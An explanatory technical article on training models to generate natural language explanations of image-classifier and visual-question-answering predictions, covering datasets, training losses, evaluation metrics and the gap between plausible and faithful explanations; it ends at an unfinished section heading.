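# Training models to explain their predictions in words from their internal representations

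## What is a trained explanation, and what is it trained from?

A natural language explanation is a sentence or short passage that gives reasons for a model's prediction. For a photograph that a classifier has labelled "western grebe", the explanation might be "because the bird has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye". An image classifier outputs only the label, so developers attach a text generator to it and train the generator on examples of explanations. Camburu's lecture slides, *Neural Networks with Natural Language Explanations*, define such models as ones that learn from explanations of correct answers during training and generate explanations of their own predictions when in use.

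The network whose prediction needs explaining is the task model. It takes an input x, here the photograph, and turns it layer by layer into lists of numbers. The list that a layer computes for a given input is an internal representation, or activation, written h. From h the task model computes its output y, the species. The explainer is a second network, or a further part of the same one, that reads h, and often y as well, and writes a sentence e:

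x → h → y, and (h, y) → e

The grebe example comes from *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), whose explainer received the predicted species and 8,192 numbers from the classifier's next-to-last layer. *Uni-NLX* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2023) describes this split between classifier and explainer as the general pipeline for explaining image tasks, but its own system merges the two into one network that writes the answer and explanation as a single string of text. In both designs, each training example consists of an input, its correct label and a sentence.

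### Learning to write word by word

An explainer learns from these triples much as other text generators do. At each position in the sentence it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the word that the person actually wrote. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the negative logarithms of those probabilities over the T words of the sentence:

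L = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, h, y)

Suppose the person wrote "it has a red eye" and the generator has reached "red". Giving "eye" a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the total loss through many small corrections to the generator's weights.

During training, the generator is given the earlier words of the person's explanation instead of its own output, and usually the correct label too. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave their generator the true label during training and the classifier's predicted label at test time. When the classifier is wrong, the generator therefore has to explain an incorrect label, although it was trained only on correct ones.

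The formula uses h only as a source of information. If h encodes the colour of the eye, the explainer can learn to mention that colour, whether or not the classifier's choice of species depended on it. The explainer can even ignore h and rely on the label, since western grebes generally have red eyes. Hendricks and colleagues call a sentence based only on the class a definition and a sentence based only on the image a description. They reserve "explanation" for text that fits both the class and the image.

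### Scoring a sentence against a human one

The easiest way to grade a generated sentence is to compare it with one that a person wrote for the same input. For example, one might compare the generated sentence "this bird has a red eye" with the human reference "the bird has a long neck and a red eye". The usual scores, BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr, come from machine translation and image captioning. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) gives the formulas for all three.

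BLEU measures the share of generated n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. Here that is 5 of 6 single words, 4 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 0 of 3 runs of four. A cap stops a generator from raising its score by repeating a word. BLEU then multiplies the geometric mean of these shares by a penalty for brevity, here exp(1 − 10/6), or about 0.51. Because one share is zero, the geometric mean is also zero, so the version of BLEU that goes up to four words gives this sensible sentence a score of zero. Chen and colleagues therefore consider BLEU a poor guide to single sentences and better suited to a whole test set.

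METEOR matches words between the two sentences, including words that share a stem, synonyms and paraphrases, so "bill" can match "beak". It combines precision (5/6 in the example) and recall (5/10) in a weighted harmonic mean, then lowers the score if the matching words are split into many chunks.

CIDEr weights each n-gram by how often it appears in the references for this image and by how rare it is across all images. It then measures the angle between the two resulting lists of weights, and averages over the references and over n from one to four. In a collection of bird pictures, "This bird has" appears for nearly every image, so it counts for very little, while "red eye" counts for a lot. *CIDEr* (2014), which introduced the score, argues that phrases common to all images probably carry less visual information.

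All of these scores reward similarity to a particular human sentence. This is a bigger problem for explanations than for captions, because a prediction can have several good reasons. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph of a girl and the question of whether she is happy. One explanation might point to her broad smile and another to the goal her team has just scored. Both may be right, but they would share almost no words. Conversely, *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde and colleagues, 2022) points out that a wrong location can make a radiological explanation clinically wrong while barely changing the score. Many studies therefore also ask people to rate the explanations.

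### The tasks and the people who wrote the sentences

Besides naming birds, much of the work on explanations uses natural language inference and visual question answering. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", and the explanation in Camburu and colleagues' data is that holding a stick implies using one's hands. In visual question answering, a model answers a written question about an image. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes the question "Is this a healthy meal?" The answer is no for a picture of a hot dog, with an explanation that mentions the hot dog and its toppings, and yes for another picture because of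 the vegetables.

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets of textual explanations and found that human annotation accounts for more than 90% of them. Most of the annotators are crowd workers, who are paid through an online marketplace to do short tasks. What they write depends heavily on what the researchers ask. *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions* (Reed, Akata and colleagues, 2016) asked for at least ten words on a bird's visual appearance and told workers not to name the species. Hendricks and colleagues trained their explainer on the resulting sentences, which were written as descriptions, not as reasons. Park and colleagues had workers complete the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) asked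 why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate answer, although the workers saw the correct answer and no model had made a prediction.

| Dataset | Task | Size | Who wrote the sentences | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB bird descriptions | Naming one of 200 bird species | 11,788 images, ten sentences each | Crowd workers, as descriptions | Reed and colleagues |
| VQA-X | Visual question answering | 32,886 question–answer pairs, 41,817 explanations | Crowd workers | Park and colleagues |
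| ACT-X | Recognising one of 397 activities in a photograph | 18,030 images, 54,090 explanations | Crowd workers | Park and colleagues |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | About 570,000 sentence pairs; one explanation per training pair, three per validation or test pair | Crowd workers | Camburu and colleagues |
| e-SNLI-VE | Inference with an image as premise | 430,796 image–hypothesis pairs | Crowd workers, mostly for e-SNLI's text pairs | *e-ViL* |
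| CoS-E | Multiple-choice commonsense questions | 8,560 questions (version 1.0) or 10,962 (version 1.11) | Crowd workers, one per question | Rajani and colleagues |
| MIMIC-NLE | Diagnosis from chest X-rays | 38,003 explanations | Radiologists, in their ordinary reports | Kayser and colleagues |

Two of these datasets reuse existing text. e-SNLI-VE takes explanations that workers wrote about a photograph's caption and attaches them to the photograph itself. This can introduce errors because a photograph shows more than its caption describes. For example, the caption "A man and woman getting married" leaves open whether the couple are inside a church, but the photograph may show an outdoor wedding. The makers filtered the training data with software and had new workers relabel and re-explain the neutral cases in the validation and test sets. For MIMIC-NLE, Kayser and colleagues searched 227,827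 radiology reports for sentences in which one finding supports another, using phrases such as "compatible with" and 12 rules. *WeNLEX* (2026) still describes MIMIC-NLE as the only known dataset of explanations for chest X-ray classification, and notes that about 77% of its explanations cite the same evidence, lung opacity.

Explanations written by crowdworkers contain patterns that a model can learn to reproduce. Wiegreffe and Marasović found the misspelt and incorrect explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" attached to 529 different questions in CoS-E, probably by one person. They also cite evidence that the explanations in e-SNLI largely follow 28 templates, even after the dataset's creators sent back the most formulaic ones to be rewritten.

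### What an explanation claims, and how to judge it

The people who wrote the explanations in these datasets were not looking at a model, which matters because of a distinction Hendricks and colleagues drew in 2016 between justifications and introspective explanations. A justification describes how the visible evidence fits the label, as in "this is a western grebe because it has red eyes". An introspective explanation describes how the network arrived at the label, as in "because filter 2 has a high activation", where a filter is one of the network's small pattern detectors. Hendricks and colleagues chose to generate justifications because they expected them to be more useful to people without detailed knowledge of computer vision. Sammani and Deligiannis likewise state in a footnote that their "explanations" give extra information about the predicted outcome and do not describe the model's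 decision-making. Both kinds of explanation use the word "because", so a reader can easily mistake a justification for an account of how the model reached its prediction.

Plausibility and faithfulness are two standards for judging a finished explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. If the grebe classifier actually relied on the open water behind the bird, the sentence about the red eye would be true of the bird and would satisfy a birdwatcher, but it would be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and believes that it reports the model's reasoning. They single out generators that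 learn from human explanations as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies. Tests of faithfulness have to examine the model's behaviour or internals, because people's opinions of the text measure only plausibility. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps its reader do something, such as decide when to rely on the model.

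### How the explainer and the task model fit together

In post-hoc training, the task model is finished and frozen, and only the explainer learns. Predictions stay exactly as they were. In joint training, both learn at once. Camburu and colleagues minimise a weighted sum,

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation

where α lies between 0 and 1. They need the weight because the explanation loss adds up over every word and would otherwise swamp the loss from a single label. The error signal from the explainer now flows back into the task model and changes h. Kayser and colleagues want this effect: it should push the X-ray classifier towards representations that contain the evidence for each diagnosis. Park and colleagues either froze or fine-tuned their question-answering model, and trained both parts together for activities.

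A survey by Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, draws a similar line between post-hoc and "in-built" methods. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone verifies it, however trustworthy the "in-built" label sounds. For example, joint training can put information about the red eye into h without making the classifier use it.

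The order of answer and explanation is a separate choice. Sun writes the two main orders as probabilities, with ŷ for the predicted answer and z for the explanation. In predict-then-explain, the answer comes first:

ŷ ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, ŷ)

In explain-then-predict, the explanation comes first and feeds into the answer:

z ~ p(z | x), then ŷ ~ p(y | x, z)

Rajani and colleagues call these "rationalization" and "reasoning". Camburu and colleagues built a stricter form of explain-then-predict, in which the network that picks the label sees only the explanation, not the two original sentences. This works only if the explanation is enough to determine the label. "A woman is a person" is not enough, since it could support entailment for one pair of sentences and contradiction for another. Sun also lists a third arrangement, in which one model generates the answer and explanation together.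 Sun notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, where a language model writes out steps before answering, also links the two.

A predict-then-explain model produces its answer first, so its explanation cannot have influenced that answer. If a model explains first, the explanation can influence the answer, but the order doesn't show where the explanation came from. The order also doesn't determine how a model is trained. For example, Camburu and colleagues' predict-then-explain model learned to predict and explain jointly.

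### Four sources of training target

Jacovi and Goldberg also observe that people cannot supply examples of faithful explanations, because if they understood the model well enough to write them, nobody would need the explainer. Training still needs a target, and researchers have used four sources. The oldest is sentences written by people, and every dataset in the table is of this kind. The second is agreement with the classifier being explained, which rewards a sentence for pointing to the same output that the classifier gave. The third is text whose content is already known. A language model processes a passage, and a second model learns to answer questions about it from the activations alone, using the passage as the source of the right answers. The fourth is measurement, in which researchers change something in the input or the activations, record how the model's output changes, and train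 the explainer to state what they found.

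## How can a sentence be generated from an image classifier's hidden layers?

The 2016 system that wrote the western grebe sentence learned from descriptions written by people. Hendricks and colleagues also rewarded its explainer when a separate program could identify the species from the sentence alone. *InterpNET* (2017) instead let its explainer read more of the classifier's layers. Both systems explain classifications of the same 200 bird species and start from the same kind of image features.

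### From a photograph to 8,192 numbers

The 2016 task model was a bird classifier with 84% accuracy. It summarised each photograph using a method from *Compact Bilinear Pooling* (Gao, Beijbom and colleagues, 2015) designed to tell similar categories apart. First, a convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across the image and produces 512 numbers for each location in a coarse grid, one per detector.

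Bilinear pooling summarizes the detectors' responses in a way that preserves which patterns occurred together. It multiplies the responses in pairs at each location, then adds up the products over all locations. Suppose one detector responds to red and another to small circles. Both respond at the same spot for a bird with a red eye, but at different spots for a bird with a black eye and a red wing. The red-and-circle total is therefore 1 for the first bird and 0 for the second. The simplest summary, which adds up each detector's responses separately, would give 1 for red and 1 for circles for both birds.

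With 512 detectors, this gives 262,144 totals (512 × 512). Gao and colleagues compressed them with a fixed random projection that roughly preserves how similar any two photographs are, and found that about 2% as many numbers worked nearly as well. The bird classifier kept 8,192 numbers, and its last layer turned them into a score for each species.

These numbers are hard for an explainer to put into words. Each one mixes many detector pairs, so no single number represents a feature such as "red eye". Each is also a sum over the whole photograph, so the water behind a grebe contributes to it along with the grebe. The explainer has to learn from examples which combinations of numbers go with which words.

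### Writing the sentence

The explainer consists of two stacked LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. At each step, the lower LSTM receives the previous word. The upper LSTM receives the lower one's output, the 8,192 image features and a vector for the predicted species, and computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The system samples a word from these probabilities, feeds it back in, and repeats until it samples an end-of-sentence marker. It then adds a stock opening such as "This is a Kentucky warbler because", so the explainer learned to generate only the description that follows "because".

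The species vector identifies the species and also summarises much of what people tend to write about it. To make these vectors, Hendricks and colleagues first trained a describer that saw only images, then averaged its internal state over all the training sentences for each species.

The first part of the training loss is the usual cross-entropy loss, averaged over a batch of N sentences, with I for the image and C for the species:

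L_R = − (1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀, …, wₜ, I, C)

The paper prints the formula without the minus sign but says that training minimises this quantity. Without the sign, minimising it would make the human sentences less likely.

This loss does little to train the explainer to mention distinguishing details, because the human-written sentences often omit them. For example, "This is a white bird with grey wings" could describe several species, and some descriptions of bronzed cowbirds omit their striking red eyes.

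### Rewarding sentences that give the species away

To encourage such details, Hendricks and colleagues trained a sentence classifier, another LSTM, to guess the species from a human description without seeing the photograph. It was right for 22% of unseen descriptions, where random guessing among 200 species would be right 0.5% of the time. They then froze it and used it as a judge. During training, the explainer samples a complete sentence w̃, and its reward is the probability that the judge gives to the correct species:

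R(w̃) = p(C | w̃)

The full loss subtracts the expected reward, with a weight λ:

L = L_R − λ E[R(w̃)]

Ordinary training can't handle the second term directly. It relies on knowing how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, but sampling picks either one word or another, so the reward of a given sentence has no usable slope. REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning, works with the probabilities of sentences instead. The expected reward is the sum of p(w̃)R(w̃) over all possible sentences, and only p depends on the explainer's weights W. Since ∇p = p ∇log p,

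∇E[R(w̃)] = Σ R(w̃) ∇p(w̃) = E[R(w̃) ∇log p(w̃)]

The right-hand side is an average over sentences that the explainer itself produces, so one sampled sentence is enough for a noisy estimate. Each training step then follows

∇L_R − λ R(w̃) ∇log p(w̃)

which makes the human sentence more likely, and also makes the sampled sentence more likely in proportion to its reward.

Suppose the explainer could write only two sentences about a bronzed cowbird. "This is a black bird" has probability 0.8 and reward 0.02, while "this is a black bird with a red eye" has probability 0.2 and reward 0.6. The expected reward is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.136. When the explainer samples a sentence, training multiplies the update that makes that sentence more likely by its reward, and this multiplier is 30 times larger for the red-eye sentence. Over many steps the red-eye sentence becomes more probable, and when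 the two are equally likely the expected reward is 0.31.

Hendricks and colleagues report in the notes to their code that the balance between the two terms can affect performance substantially, and that weights of 110 for the word loss and 20 for the reward worked best. They first trained the explainer on the word loss alone, then added the reward when they fine-tuned it.

The judge has no access to the photograph or the bird classifier's internals, so a sentence about a red eye earns the same reward regardless of whether the eye is visible or the classifier relied on it. The reward also depends on the correct species rather than the one the classifier predicted. Some later systems instead reward agreement with the classifier.

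### What the image, the label and the reward each contributed

Hendricks and colleagues trained versions of the explainer with parts removed. For the "class rank" in the table, they compared each generated sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species, ranked the species by similarity, and noted the correct species' position. The last column gives the average rank two experienced bird watchers gave each version's sentences.

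| Explainer reads | Reward | METEOR | CIDEr | Class rank (1 is best) | Bird watchers' rank (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | No | 27.7 | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Class only | No | 27.9 | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Image and class | No | 28.1 | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Image only | Yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
| Class only | Yes | 28.6 | 51.7 | 15.5 | Not ranked |
| Image and class | Yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

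The full model has the best score in every column, and most of its lead comes from the reward. Adding the reward raises CIDEr by 12.0 points for the version that takes both image and class as input, and by 9.9 points for the image-only version, which isn't given the species when it generates a sentence. So a reward for identifying the species also made the sentences more like those people wrote about the individual photographs.

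The class-only rows are more troubling. An explainer given only the species writes the same sentence for every photograph of that species, yet without the reward it scores slightly higher than one given the image. With the reward it scores 51.7, five points below the full model. CIDEr and METEOR can therefore be fairly high for text that uses nothing from the photograph except the predicted class.

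The image did have some influence. Many downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head, and the class-only explainer mentioned it for every downy woodpecker. In the paper's examples, the full model mentioned the spot for a bird that had it and left it out for one that didn't. But the label could also outweigh the image. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the explainer a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured species, it described colours that the swallow didn't have. The classifier's own mistakes had a similar effect. It took one Laysan albatross, a white-headed seabird, for a cactus wren, and the explainer justified this with "a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak". The researchers considered that sentence relevant to the image, but it also resembles the standard description of a cactus wren. They computed the scores in the table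 only on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, and report the same trends for the full set.

The judge correctly identified the species from 59.13% of the full model's sentences, compared with 22.32% for the image-only version without the reward. Hendricks and colleagues call this measure unfair because some of the models were trained to score well with the same judge. The judge identified the species from only 22% of human descriptions, even though the people who wrote them were looking at the bird. Some of the gap between the full model and people must come from the intended preference for distinctive features, but some may come from the model using whichever words the judge associates with a species.

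### What people made of the sentences

The bird watchers separated the versions much less clearly than the CIDEr scores did. They ranked the sentences of five versions for 91 randomly chosen photographs. The average ranks ran only from 2.78 to 3.22, and random ordering would give every version an average of 3. With 91 photographs, chance alone moves such an average by 0.1 or more, so the full model's lead of 0.14 over the class-only version is too small to show which was better. The image-only version with the reward came last, behind the plain describer, although its CIDEr score was almost ten points higher.

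A second test used crowd workers and one photograph from each of the 200 species. Five workers read each sentence and chose which of two photographs it belonged to. A sentence passed if at least four of the five chose correctly. The full model's explanations passed for 56% of the photographs and the plain descriptions for 52%, a difference of about eight photographs.

Neither test measured whether the sentences were true. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Grounding Visual Explanations* because they suspected that the 2016 model named features typical of a species whether or not they appeared in the photograph. For 2,000 test photographs, crowd workers marked whether each noun phrase, such as "red beak", matched the bird. About 77% of the 2016 model's phrases did, but only 52% of its sentences were entirely correct.

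Their remedy was a "phrase critic". It takes 100 sentences sampled from the 2016 model, splits them into phrases and uses a separate network to find the region of the photograph that best fits each phrase. It then scores every sentence, and the system outputs the highest-scoring one that is also fluent. The critic learned from pairs of sentences, one written by a human and the other a copy with altered details, such as "yellow beak" in place of "yellow belly". Training pushed the true sentence's score at least one point above the false one's. The share of correct sentences rose to 62%. In one remaining error, the system called a black beak red because the bird was holding a red fruit. The critic makes explanations match the photograph more closely, but it has no access to the classifier's reasons either.

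### Reading every layer

The 2016 explainer read a single layer of the classifier. *InterpNET* starts from the idea that a network's reasoning is represented in its internal activations, so an explainer that receives all of them should be able to put that reasoning into words. The method joins the layers end to end into one long list:

r(x) = [f₁, f₂, f₃]

For a classifier with one hidden layer, f₁ is the input, f₂ the hidden layer and f₃ the class probabilities. Take a tiny network with the input x = (1, 2) and two hidden units. The first unit computes 1 − 2 = −1, and the network replaces negative results with 0. The second computes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. So f₂ = (0, 1.5). Let the score for class A be the sum of the hidden values, 1.5, and let class B score 0. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, which gives e^1.5 / (e^1.5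 + 1) ≈ 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B. The combined list is

r(x) = (1, 2, 0, 1.5, 0.82, 0.18)

An LSTM takes this list as input and learns to write the human sentence. The LSTM's error signal travels back through its own layers and stops at r(x), which the training program treats as fixed numbers. Only the classification error changes the weights that produced the 0, the 1.5 and the 0.82. The classifier therefore makes the same predictions as it would without the explainer, even if both networks train at the same time.

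According to *Code to reproduce InterpNET*, the instructions that accompany the program, the input was 8,192 precomputed compact bilinear features rather than a photograph. "All layers" therefore means the layers of a small classifier placed on top of those features. The convolutional layers that turn pixels into features, where much of the processing needed to recognise a bird happens, are not part of r(x).

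| What the explainer reads | METEOR |
|---|---|
| Input features only | 32.2 |
| Class probabilities only | 35.0 |
| All layers, one hidden layer | 36.1 |
| All layers, two hidden layers | 37.9 |
| All layers, three hidden layers | 31.7 |

*InterpNET* compares its best METEOR score, 37.9, with the 2016 model's 29.2. Most of that gap probably has little to do with hidden layers, because the features-only version scores 4.5 points higher than the 2016 image-only describer, which reads the same kind of input and scored 27.7. One possible reason is that the *InterpNET* code compares each sentence with ten human references, while the 2016 paper mentions five sentences per image, though Reed and colleagues had collected ten. METEOR keeps the best match among the references, so additional references can raise a score but never lower it. *InterpNET* also states that every version beats the 2016 model,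 but its table shows two with lower CIDEr scores, 54.3 and 55.5 against 56.7.

### Is the reasoning in the activations?

*InterpNET* generates explanations from a classifier's activations, which must hold the basis for its answer because the classifier computes the answer from them alone. The scores provide little evidence that the explainer extracts this reasoning and puts it into words.

Class probabilities alone account for 2.8 points of the best version's 5.7-point lead over the features-only version, so about half of the improvement requires no access to the classifier's internal workings. The classifier computes these 200 probabilities from the 8,192 features, so they can't contain anything about the photograph that the features lack. But they make the likely species easy to read off, which helps because people describe birds of the same species in similar words. The class-only explainer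 of 2016 also benefited from this similarity.

The rest of the improvement is hard to credit to the hidden layers, because r(x) also includes the input features. The version with one hidden layer scores 1.1 points higher than the class probabilities, but the gain could come from the hidden layer, the features, or both. None of the five versions tests this by combining features and probabilities without a hidden layer. Each depth also requires a different classifier, so the rows differ in more than the explainer's input. More access to the computation didn't reliably produce better sentences either. With three hidden layers, the score drops below that of the features alone, even though the explainer still receives all of those features, perhaps because the longer list made overfitting easier.

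In one example from the paper, the version given only the class probabilities and the version given only the image features produced the same sentence for a photograph of a tree sparrow. Neither version had the classifier's steps between the features and the probabilities.

Even a clear result on METEOR would not have settled the question, because the reference sentences describe birds rather than a classifier's decisions. Reed and colleagues had also told the workers to leave out the background. If a classifier recognises grebes by the open water around them, the training sentences give the explainer no examples of saying so, and saying so would lower its score.

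Later research has measured how much the content of a classifier's features can differ from the basis of its decision. In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) studied methods that pick phrases from a list of candidates and need no training sentences. To test a phrase, they shifted a classifier's features slightly in the phrase's direction and checked whether the score of the predicted class rose. An older method, Text-To-Concept, picks the phrases that best match the features of the whole image. Across five classifiers, between 35% and 49% of its top phrases lowered the score. A newer method, from *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), tries to isolate the features that matter for the decision. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, both methods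 produced phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground". There were seeds in the picture, but these phrases would suit many other birds equally well.

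## How do visual question answering models explain their answers?

The evidence a model should cite when it answers a question about a photograph depends on the question. For the same picture, the evidence may be on the plate for "Is this a healthy meal?" and in the window for "Is it daytime?" The explainer therefore needs the question and the answer as well as the image. In 2018, Park and colleagues built the Pointing and Justification model (PJ-X), which writes an explanatory sentence and produces a heat map of the image regions that support it. Later systems integrated the text generator more closely with the answering model, until a single network wrote both the answer and the explanation. Nearly all of these systems learned from explanations written by people.

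### Multiplying the question, the image and the answer

PJ-X consists of an answering model and an explainer. The answering model passes the photograph through a convolutional network, ResNet-152, and takes 2,048 numbers for each cell of a 14 × 14 grid. An LSTM turns the question into another list of numbers. The model multiplies each cell's numbers by the question's, element by element, so the question can strengthen some visual features and weaken others. Two small layers turn each cell's products into a score, and a softmax turns the 196 scores into an attention map, a set of weights that add up to one. The model takes the weighted sum of the image features, combines it with the question again and picks one of 3,000 answers.

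The explainer repeats this procedure with the answer included. Let hₗ be the answering model's combined question and image features at cell l, and let a be a list of numbers that represents the answer. The explainer computes

zₗ = (W hₗ + b) ⊙ a

where W and b are learned and ⊙ means multiplication element by element. It rescales the products, turns each zₗ into a score sₗ, and computes its own attention map and a weighted sum of the image features fₗ:

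αₗ = exp(sₗ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), v = Σₗ αₗ fₗ

Finally, it passes v and the question features through learned layers, then multiplies the two outputs together and by a. An LSTM generates the explanation from the product.

The explainer's map depends on the answer it has to justify. Suppose a picture has only two cells, a hot dog with features (3, 0) and some vegetables with features (0, 2), and the answer "no" has the numbers (1, 0.1). Multiplying each cell's features by the answer's numbers gives (3, 0) and (0, 0.2). If each cell's score is the sum of its products, the scores are 3 and 0.2, and the hot dog gets 94% of the weight. If the answer were "yes", with the numbers (0.1, 1), the scores would be 0.3 and 2, and the vegetables would get 85%.

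Park and colleagues trained the explainer only on the labels and the human-written sentences, without marking where in the image it should attend. Its attention map still improved, because attending to the right place makes the person's words easier to predict. For activity recognition, which has no question, they set the question features to 1 so that multiplying by them changes nothing.

They compared the full explainer with two other versions, one without an attention map and one trained on ordinary image descriptions. The human columns in the table give the percentage of explanations that at least two of three judges considered at least as good as the human-written one.

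| Version | Answer given to the explainer | BLEU-4, VQA-X | BLEU-4, ACT-X | Human, VQA-X | Human, ACT-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explainer | Correct | 19.8 | 24.5 | 45.1 | 38.2 |
| No attention map | Correct | 18.0 | 16.9 | 40.1 | 21.4 |
| Trained on descriptions | Correct | 6.1 | 6.9 | 34.5 | 22.9 |
| Full explainer | Predicted | 19.5 | 15.3 | Not rated | Not rated |

The attention map helped on both datasets, and much more on ACT-X. Training on descriptions led to much lower BLEU-4 scores, but part of that gap probably comes from style, since the reference sentences are explanations and BLEU rewards shared wording. Human judges saw a smaller difference on VQA-X. On ACT-X, they rated the version trained on descriptions slightly above the one without attention, although its BLEU-4 score was less than half as high.

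Giving the explainer the predicted label instead of the correct one barely changed BLEU-4 on VQA-X but lowered it from 24.5 to 15.3 on ACT-X. When the label is wrong, the explanation tends to be wrong too. For example, PJ-X labelled a man painting the inside of a house as "vacuuming" and explained that he was "standing in a living room and pushing a vacuum cleaner". Park and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the explainer is consistent with the answering model. The cases show that the explainer is consistent with the label, but it receives "vacuuming" as an input, so it could mention a vacuum cleaner without any information about why the answering model chose that label.

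### Two attention maps

Park and colleagues also asked people to outline the objects or regions that best justified each answer. To compare a model's map with these outlines, they ranked the 196 cells by weight in both and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

On VQA-X, the explainer's map reached a correlation of 0.342 and the answering model's map reached 0.221. On ACT-X, the figures were 0.393 and 0.010. The authors conclude that learning to write explanations helps a model point to the evidence. The improvement comes from that training, because neither model was trained on the human outlines and only the explainer was trained on the human sentences.

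However, the answering model chose its answer using its own map, and the explainer computed the better map afterwards, with the answer as one of its inputs. A user who sees the explainer's map learns where a person would look for support. The activity results show how misleading this could be. Park and colleagues also measured how much weight would have to move, and how far, to turn each map into the human one, so lower scores are better. The answering model's map scored 4.78, a map that spreads its weight evenly over the image scored 3.25, and the explainer's map scored 2.54. The answering model's attention was therefore further from the human regions than an even spread, yet the explainer's map would suggest to a user that the system had attended to a sensible part of the image.

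The comparison doesn't prove that the answering model relied on the wrong evidence, because an attention weight measures how much of a cell enters the sum, not what later layers do with it. Park and colleagues call their model's output a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization", like one person explaining what another did, and don't claim to have explained the answering model's reasoning.

### Linking words to the objects behind the answer

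Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, tried to make the explanation depend on the same objects as the answer. Their answering model first divides the photograph into as many as 80 segments, such as a surfer, a surfboard and a wave, and gives each one an attention weight. They froze this model after training it. The explainer receives the segments' features only in weighted form, multiplied by representations of the question and the answer. If the answering model gives a segment almost no weight, the explainer therefore receives numbers close to zero for it. PJ-X's explainer, by contrast, could use the original image features and select its own region.

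For each word, a small extra layer estimates whether the word should come from the image or from the sentence so far. If a noun relies mainly on the image, the system links it to the image segment that gets the most attention when the word is generated, and shows the two in the same colour. An explanation has 1.6 linked words on average.

Wu and Mooney also changed the training data. People had written the explanations in VQA-X without seeing what the answering model attended to, so some of them cite objects that hardly affected its answer. To find these, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which estimates from gradients how much each part of an image contributes to an output. They computed one list of contributions for the answer and one for the human explanation, then took the cosine similarity of the two lists:

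S = cos(g(answer), g(explanation))

Suppose the surfer, wave and surfboard contribute 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 to the answer "surfing". An explanation with contributions of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 has a similarity of 0.98 to the answer. An explanation mostly about the wave, with contributions of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, has a similarity of 0.24. Wu and Mooney set the threshold at 0.3, so training would use the first explanation and skip the second. They also added 1 − S to the loss, which trains the explainer to rely on the same segments as the answer.

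After filtering, about 15,000 of the 29,000 training explanations remained. To separate the effect of the filter from that of having less data, Wu and Mooney trained another version on 15,000 explanations chosen at random.

| Training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Grad-CAM similarity | LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 at random | 24.1 | 83.4 | 0.38 | 0.601 |
| 15,000 after filtering | 24.7 | 85.1 | 0.45 | 0.651 |
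| After filtering, with the added loss | 25.1 | 86.7 | 0.56 | 0.705 |

Grad-CAM similarity is weak evidence of faithfulness because the filter and the loss both use it. The LIME score is more independent. LIME hides a random set of segments 256 times for each image and fits a simple linear model to find which segments most affect the answer. Wu and Mooney measured how similar the segments linked in the explanation were to these influential ones. For the scores in the table, LIME could select two segments. These scores rose by 0.05 with the filter and by another 0.05 with the added loss, so the training brought the explanations closer to the objects that mattered for the answer.

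The LIME score can still be high for an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. It compares segments by appearance, so an explanation can score well by linking to one person when the answer depended on a similar-looking person nearby. It also checks only which objects the sentence refers to. If the model recognised surfing just from a board and some water, the sentence "the man is riding a wave on a surfboard" would name the right objects but add an action that may have played no part in the answer.

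This attempt reduced text quality only a little. An explainer trained on all 29,000 explanations had a slightly higher CIDEr score (88.8) but a slightly lower BLEU-4 score (24.4). All of these versions scored well above PJ-X.

### Pretrained language models and fluent text without the picture

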